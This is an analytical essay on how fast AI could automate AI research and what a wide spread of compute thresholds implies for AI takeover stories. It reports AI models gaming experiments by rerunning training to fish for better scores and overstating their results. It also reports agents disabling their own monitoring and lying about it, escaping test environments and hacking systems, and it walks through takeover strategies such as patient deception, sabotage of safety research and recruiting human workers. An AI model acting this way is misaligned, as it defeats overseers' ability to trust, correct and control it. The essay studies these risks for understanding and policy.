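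Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. AI could make AI research much faster while most laboratories still depended on human hands. Part of the argument still holds, though, because AI researchers also have to run projects that last months, coordinate with colleagues and notice when a result is wrong, and much other remote work requires the same abilities. In 2025, Erdil concluded that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general.

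AI research could also speed up before AI can do the whole job. If AI takes over the coding, researchers can spend the time they save on the rest of their work. Erdil and Barnett pointed out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic effect, and took this as a sign that the remaining tasks limit progress. That was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2025, but the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 makes it less convincing.

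### Do better algorithms require more chips?

Researchers test algorithms to find out whether they work, and these tests use compute. If hardware is fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Erdil and Barnett noticed that, among the kinds of software they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. They thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

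Economists can express the objection with the formula that describes bottlenecks between tasks, here with only two inputs:

speed of software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × research labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today. If ρ is below zero, compute limits the speed no matter how much research labor AI adds. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. The table shows how much faster software would progress if hardware stayed fixed.

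| Research labor | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times as fast | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 times | 20 times | 316 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | No limit |

If the manufacturing figure applied to AI research, progress would never reach six times today's pace, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Forethought considers such a low limit implausible because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory offers few similar opportunities.

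Forethought also gives reasons not to apply the manufacturing figure to AI research at all. Such studies typically cover businesses whose ratio of labor to equipment varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganize around whatever is abundant. Fast AI researchers might reorganize in weeks.

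Forethought's best reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size at the end of the past decade than at the start. Algorithms kept improving anyway.

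This reply is weaker for improvements that appear only at large scale, because small experiments could easily miss them. Erdil thinks most important improvements are like this, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this view. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research. Forethought guesses that it is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early part of an explosion largely intact but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude.

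### Would research be the best use of AI?

Erdil and Barnett's third argument is that developers should earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building AI scientists, so most of AI's economic effect should come from office work. They calculate from official statistics and other estimates that private and public research together account for only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. US businesses also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

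Even if most of this is true, an explosion could still happen. Researchers at a few AI companies are a tiny part of the labor force, so a developer can automate their work with a small share of its chips and sell the rest of its computing power to customers. The developer also keeps much of the benefit, because faster research gives it a better model to sell. Anthropic already uses its own models heavily. By August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for each hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

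In April 2025, Erdil estimated a roughly 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He did not consider his arguments against such an explosion very strong, and thought it about as likely as not if they failed. These figures imply that he gave his arguments roughly a 20% chance of failing.

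Forethought gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. At the normal rate of software progress, about threefold a year, that rise would take about ten and a half years. Achieving it in one year would require roughly the speed that Erdil described, but for the whole year instead of a few months. Forethought therefore gave higher odds than Erdil to a more demanding event, although it set no date by which the event had to happen.

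### Can AI invent new methods?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI can make a discovery in AI research from start to finish. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. For comparison, they used a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access.

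By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything.

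GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorized the human method and scored highest by rebuilding part of it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several bad results. These models therefore fall below the threshold for this kind of research both because they lack ideas and because they struggle to carry them out.

One invention is a small sample, but other tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies and contrasts them with evaluations where agents now make progress because success is easy to verify. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete without internet access to train a network as quickly as possible. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

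### How much AI research does AI already do?

Most work at an AI company is more routine than inventing a training method. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track how much of a company's work AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

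By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The speed of the rise suggests that many research tasks have similar thresholds. At fifteenfold yearly growth, effective compute rises by about 0.6 orders of magnitude in six months. If AI came to lead a quarter of the work in that time, then at the same rate it would lead all of the work after a rise of about 2.4 orders of magnitude, or 4.7 if effective compute at Anthropic grew twice as fast. Both ranges are much narrower than the ten orders of magnitude in the worked example.

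This estimate could easily be wrong. Claude rated its own work, and some of the rise may have come from employees learning to delegate tasks that earlier models could already do. The straight line also projects only when AI can lead a task under supervision. AI had not reached full autonomy on any of the work, and the range would be wider if doing so takes much more compute.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

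From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public part relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

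The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

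METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes far more than doubling the work of each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reasons that growth in physical compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labor matter equally, as in the table's column for ρ = 0, the labor required rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates about ten times, close to the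 twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The same acceleration is possible with the more pessimistic ρ of −0.4. It would take 5 to 22 times as much labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and software progress would still be well below the ceiling of 5.7 times the earlier pace. METR's finding therefore shows that AI can speed up research considerably while people still direct it, but we cannot tell from it whether a shortage of compute will stop the acceleration later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment.

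METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that doesn't rely on employees' impressions. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a clear numerical goal, and AI is strongest on tasks of that kind.

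The amount of code researchers produce can grow much more than their progress does. In an example from a discussion of an article by Thomas Kwa of METR, researchers spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, so even instant coding could at most double what they achieve. Checking AI's work could become such a limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention already limits how much Anthropic gets from its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

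### Why some forecasters expect research to be automated first

The AI Futures Project treats automating research as a separate stage from automating coding. Its model, explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimates how much effective compute AI needs to take over coding at a leading company, using evidence such as task lengths, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. A later milestone is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

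In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought that milestone forward to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave several reasons.

- METR's figures imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.
- If AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate, it will probably reach the milestone by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration.
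- Extending Anthropic's graph of how much research AI leads gives a similar date, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was earlier still, because the model lets each gain in automation speed up the next.

These methods give similar results partly because they share evidence. All of them draw on data from one company, and some rely on Claude's ratings or on employees' opinions of their own speed. The methods also assume that the hardest parts of research will be automated at about the same rate as the easier parts, but the models in Epoch AI's test failed at the hardest parts.

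The evidence from 2026 suggests that the compute thresholds for automating different parts of AI research differ considerably. Coding and improving a measurable result have low thresholds, and AI's help with them already speeds up progress. Inventing methods and judging results have higher thresholds, perhaps at least as high as those of the skilled office work that the newest models failed to do well enough in Hong's tests. If these parts of research prove as hard to automate as the hardest office work, an explosion would begin only after AI had automated much of the office work people do.

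Automating physical work seems much further off. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices kept falling at past rates, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%. Better software could make robots more capable within months, but factories would still have to produce them cheaply and in large numbers. Early automation of AI research could therefore end desk work suddenly but leave people doing much of the physical work for years.

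## What does a wide spread imply for stories of sudden AI takeover?

Many warnings about AI describe a sudden takeover, in which an AI system, or many copies of one, seizes control before people can respond. These stories usually begin with misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI with little power can do little harm, so a sudden takeover also needs the following conditions.

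- Little time passes between AI that cannot overpower people and AI that can. Otherwise weaker systems would probably try and fail first, and people would learn from the attempts.
- The leading system is far ahead of all others. Otherwise rival developers, governments and their AI systems could resist it.
- People get little warning that they can use. A warning doesn't help much if it comes too late, if nobody agrees on what it means, or if the people who could act on it would lose by doing so.

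These conditions are fairly easy to meet if the compute thresholds of all tasks lie close together. If the thresholds are many orders of magnitude apart, anyone who predicts a sudden takeover has to explain why the last stretch of automation would be so short.

### A detailed takeover story

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. When it came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, although its median dates were somewhat later. It thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

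The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI's help. The speedup reaches threefold in January 2027 and fiftyfold in September, when the company makes a year's progress every week. China steals one of its models in February 2027, so the leading Chinese developer stays only about two months behind.

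In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs in September 2027 that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. It does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. In the darker of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

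Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. By December 2027, people have probably lost their last realistic chance to keep control, but most of them don't notice. In 2028, workers build factories under Agent-5's direction that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The AI waits until mid-2030, after merging with its Chinese rival, to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

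The table shows what the main steps assume about compute thresholds.

| Step | Date in the story | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best programmers | March 2027 | Coding has a lower threshold than the rest of AI research |
| AI outperforms people at all AI research | August 2027 | The rest of research is only slightly harder, or automated coding speeds up the crossing |
| AI far outperforms people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | Automated research speeds up the crossing, and the AI can quickly teach itself other fields |
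| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | October 2027 | None about thresholds, since the members mainly fear losing the race with China |
| Factories make a million robots a month | End of 2028 | Better designs and human labor make up for what robots cannot yet do |
| AI attacks | Mid-2030 | Machines can do all the work that the AI needs to survive |

The story in AI 2027 doesn't depend on all the thresholds being close together. OpenBrain automates coding months before it can automate the judgment that research takes. The speed comes mostly from a software intelligence explosion. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, improving them by ten orders of magnitude takes 21 years. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, it would take about five months, unless the algorithms reached a limit first.

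But the step to superhuman ability in every field also assumes that the remaining thresholds lie close together for a good enough learner. Agent-5 has no special training in most fields, yet it soon surpasses the best experts in any field it studies. If each field needed its own data and slow practice in the real world, OpenBrain could have an AI that is brilliant at AI research in November and still lack one that is a competent general or diplomat in December.

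In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, accepts that the process would take decades if bottlenecks seriously slowed both AI progress and automation. He and his co-authors reject the bottleneck on AI progress because they expect better researchers to use compute more efficiently.

### Why gradual automation makes a sudden takeover harder

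If the amounts of compute needed to automate different tasks are far apart, and nothing speeds up progress from one to the next, businesses will use weaker AI for years before anyone builds a system that could overpower people. The weaker systems will make mistakes and sometimes misbehave. People will still run the power stations and data centers, so they can switch a system off and study what went wrong.

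In the 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu gave several arguments of this kind. Besiroglu thought takeover stories often put extremely capable AI into a world that has done almost nothing to adapt to it. If poor coordination between AI and people caused danger or waste, everyone would have a strong incentive to fix it as AI spread. Besiroglu also expected thousands of organizations to bring about the transition, so no single laboratory's decisions would matter as much as OpenBrain's do.

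Erdil doubted that AI would form a separate economy that could turn against the human one, because AI can use existing suppliers and markets much more cheaply than it could replace them. It would therefore develop within human laws and norms, which would also help AI systems cooperate with one another. By the time AI did most of the world's work, it might already receive most of the world's income. It would then gain little by seizing the rest, and would lose something by breaking the rules.

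A wide spread also reduces the value of a lead. The share of tasks that only the leader's AI can do is roughly:

lead in years × orders of magnitude gained per year ÷ spread of thresholds

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a developer six months ahead of its rival has about half an order of magnitude more of it. If the compute needed to automate different tasks spans two orders of magnitude, the leader's AI can do an additional 27% of all tasks. If it spans ten, the lead adds only about 5%. But if progress becomes ten times as fast, the same six-month lead adds 54%, even with the wider spread. This faster progress is why OpenBrain can be so powerful although its Chinese rival is only two months behind.

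Erdil doubted that even a year's lead would make a country confident enough to start a war. Russia's missiles from the 1970s or China's from 1990 might still deter an attack by a country with today's technology. But such deterrence protects states from one another, and would be less useful against an AI that both sides relied on.

More time would also let governments build defenses. In a slower scenario from the European think tank CFG, major incidents stay rare even as AI becomes more capable in fields such as cybersecurity. Governments encourage businesses to adopt AI-based defenses, help citizens recognize faked videos, and work toward a voluntary international agreement on biological risks.

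Erdil thought that people would learn more from such experience than from plans made in advance. Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks, more than it actually caused in six years of war. Among other things, the planners overestimated how accurately aircraft could bomb at night and underestimated how well firefighters could limit the damage. The example supports adapting as problems appear, but only if the first failures are small enough to recover from.

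### Continuous progress can still be fast

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an older case against sudden takeoff in a 2018 essay. He reasoned that a weaker version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, so it should transform the world before the powerful version arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the resulting prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth will average about 19% a year for four years before it reaches 100% in any single year.

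This prediction is compatible with a much narrower spread of thresholds than Erdil and Besiroglu seem to have in mind. Christiano expected years, not decades, between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI, and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. The prediction is also about output, so it could fail if regulation kept useful AI out of the economy while developers continued to improve it.

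AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examined whether AI might advance in one large jump. It measured the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that one is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but it considered the question open.

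Even without a sudden jump, the change could be too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but would still be deadly to ski down. Davidson's median estimate for going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks is three years, which is gradual compared with an overnight jump but shorter than most terms of government.

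People also need time to make decisions, and AI may not give them more of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the technological changes of the past century happening in ten years. If everything else had sped up too, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If people had not sped up, it would have been as though they were awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but elections, court cases and public debates would still take about as long as they do now. Ten years of gradual automation may therefore leave less time for careful decisions than ten years normally would.

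### A takeover may need only some tasks

An AI might need only a limited set of skills to overthrow a government, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and it might acquire them long before it could do everything else, such as running a kindergarten. This possibility weakens the argument from a wide spread, which assumes that an AI able to take over can also do most other work.

Models of automation can't be used to predict when this would happen. Davidson notes that his model can be used to estimate when AI could automate 30% of research, but not when AI will be better than people at persuasion or deception. He thinks AI that could replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. That suggests the danger will probably have arrived by the time such AI exists, but it could arrive earlier.

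Suppose there are 100 tasks with thresholds spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do ten more. Suppose also that a takeover requires 15 particular tasks. AI cannot succeed until it can do the hardest of them, so that task determines the date. The last two columns count the years from the point where compute reaches the bottom of the range. In one, effective compute grows twelvefold a year throughout. In the other, growth slows to a doubling each year after the first five years.

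| Where the 15 tasks fall | Average threshold (orders of magnitude) | Hardest threshold | Share of all tasks AI can do by then | Years, fast growth | Years, growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 easiest | 0.8 | 1.5 | 15% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The 14 easiest and number 90 | 1.3 | 9 | 90% | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| Scattered at random | About 5 | About 9.5 | About 95% | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| The 15 hardest | 9.3 | 10 | 100% | 9.3 | 20.3 |

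If the tasks needed for a takeover are the 15 easiest, a wide spread gives almost no protection. AI could take over while people still did 85% of all work, and neither slower growth nor a longer tail of hard tasks would delay it. If the 15 tasks are instead scattered across the range of difficulty, AI will usually be able to do nearly everything before it can do all of them. When it can do half of all tasks, the chance that these include all 15 is about one in 100,000.

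The second row shows why an average is misleading. Fourteen of the required skills are easy, so the average threshold is almost four orders of magnitude lower than in the scattered case. Yet the takeover comes only slightly sooner, because it still can't happen until AI can do task 90.

AI would probably acquire the skills for a real takeover at different times. Hacking should come early, since it resembles programming and a computer can check whether an attack worked. Persuasion is harder to test, and AI in 2026 still had trouble with long projects and with judging its own results. Handling weapons, repairing machines and guarding buildings could come much later, because these tasks need robots.

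However, there may be several ways to take over, and only one has to work. If one plan needs robots but another needs only money, hacking and friendly officials, the date of a takeover depends on the hardest task in the easier plan. Defenders can make each plan harder, for example by using the same AI to find and repair the security flaws that an attacker would exploit. With more time, they could therefore add to the set of 15 tasks, but they could also fail to do so, since nobody knows in advance which plan an AI would choose.

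### People might do the remaining tasks

An AI could also get people to do the work it cannot do itself, by paying, persuading or deceiving them. In the second row of the table, hiring people for task 90 would lower the requirement from nine orders of magnitude to 1.4. These people wouldn't have to know what the work was for. In *AI 2027*, workers who have lost their jobs to AI take well-paid work building its factories, with phones and smart glasses showing them what to do.

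Patel gave examples of conquerors who depended on the people they conquered. The Spanish relied heavily on local labor to mine silver in the Americas. The East India Company took over India even though it had few British employees there compared with the number of Indians. These examples suggest that AI could gain power long before it could do without human workers.

Depending on people is still risky for the AI. Workers might become suspicious, talk to one another or stop working, and a plan that needs thousands of them is hard to keep secret. Killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI that could not yet maintain power plants and make chips. In AXRP's 2026 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the AIs in the story are in no hurry and wait until they can almost certainly survive on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* likewise puts an attack in 2030 at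 the earliest, after AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

A wide spread would therefore delay some kinds of takeover more than others. If physical work has very high thresholds, an AI that depends on human workers has a strong reason to keep them alive, perhaps for decades. It could gain control of the government or the army sooner. In the story, people lose control about two and a half years before the attack, and a slower robot industry would mainly lengthen this interval. People could use the extra years only if they realized they had lost control and could still agree to stop cooperating.

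### Power can change hands abruptly

An AI may gain power all at once even if its abilities rise smoothly. A small improvement can turn a likely defeat into a likely victory, as it can in a war or an election. An AI that expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt would also have good reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. If its chance of success rose steadily from 1% to 90% over nine years and it waited for 90%, people would see nine years of good behavior followed by a takeover attempt. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup in December 2027, but it prefers to gain influence quietly because people might still be able to shut it down.

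For this to happen without warning, every earlier system with similar goals would have to be just as patient. Such patience is a difficult skill, because the AI has to understand its situation, judge its chances correctly and keep up a deception for years. If that skill has a high threshold, weaker systems will make clumsy attempts first, giving people a chance to learn from them. But if the threshold is low, there could be few useful warnings even when progress is gradual, however widely the other thresholds are spread.

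An abrupt change of power would also need many AI systems to act together. In the interview with Patel, Erdil conceded that once AI did most of the work in the economy, AI systems could probably take over if they coordinated. But he questioned whether they would see themselves as one group, and asked, by comparison, why young people don't unite against everyone else. He also noted that the United States could easily conquer many weaker countries but doesn't, largely because it would gain so little.

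Patel replied that many AI systems would be copies of one another, which should make it easier for them to cooperate. Conquerors also don't have to be united to win. During the conquest of Mexico, Hernán Cortés had to fight other Spaniards sent to arrest him, and the native population still lost. The design of the AI industry may matter as much as the thresholds. A thousand businesses using copies of the same model give less protection than a thousand using different models, because a hidden fault in the shared model would affect them all.

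Besiroglu argued that conflicting goals alone rarely lead to war. Wars also tend to involve mistakes about the other side's strength, or demands on which neither side will compromise. Without these, both sides usually do better by negotiating. Patel pointed out that people might negotiate from such a weak position that they accepted very little. A peaceful settlement could then leave AI in control without a sudden takeover.

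### Control can also slip away slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever plots against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to please the same people they depend on for labor.

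The process could unfold as follows.

1. Businesses that let AI make decisions outperform those that insist on close human supervision, so the others have to copy them or close.
2. Less money goes to workers, who therefore have less influence as consumers. Strikes also become less effective.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
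4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people become richer through investments or government payments but have less and less say in how the world develops. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people struggle to afford necessities. Ordinary economic statistics might look excellent in both cases.

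A wide spread of thresholds gives this process more time, but it also preserves some of people's influence. As long as the economy cannot grow without certain human work, the people who do that work can demand high wages and refuse to cooperate. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising indefinitely if the hardest tasks form a thick enough tail. Influence would then depend on who does those tasks, so nurses and electricians might keep much of it while former office workers had almost none.

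The loss of influence could also begin before AI reaches a task's threshold. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and businesses to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If students avoid a profession for ten years because they expect AI to take it over, the profession may have few experienced people left even if the AI arrives late. A forecast of gradual automation gives everyone more time to react this way.

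Slow and sudden losses of control can also occur together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. For instance, a country that had handed its power grid and food distribution to AI over 20 years might be unable to cope with a single failure it could have managed at the start.

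*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption is fairly demanding if automation takes decades, because AI would have to keep advancing through many elections, recessions and waves of job losses, any of which might lead voters to restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another, and that countries and companies that held back would lose ground to others. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

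Erdil and Besiroglu were less worried. Besiroglu thought people could benefit greatly from belonging to a much larger economy even if AI made most of its decisions. Erdil doubted that, even without AI, biological humans would still be making all the important decisions in a million years. This is partly a disagreement about values, so measuring compute thresholds can't settle it. Someone who regards the loss of control itself as a disaster has little reason to be reassured by a forecast that it will happen slowly.

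### Have warnings come, and has anyone used them?

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether weaker AI gives useful warnings. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

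These cases fit the prediction that AI will fail visibly while people still do essential work. The agents did not wait for a better opportunity, and OpenAI was able to find and describe what they had done. But people cannot tell from the incidents they notice how many they have missed. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. At the start of the test, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company has since begun to monitor these runs for its most capable models.

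Governments have responded more slowly. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

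Such delays matter more the faster AI crosses the thresholds. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and thresholds span ten orders of magnitude, AI becomes able to do about another 3% of tasks in the three months that Australia waited to hear about the breach. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from slightly better than the best human researchers to vastly better in three months.
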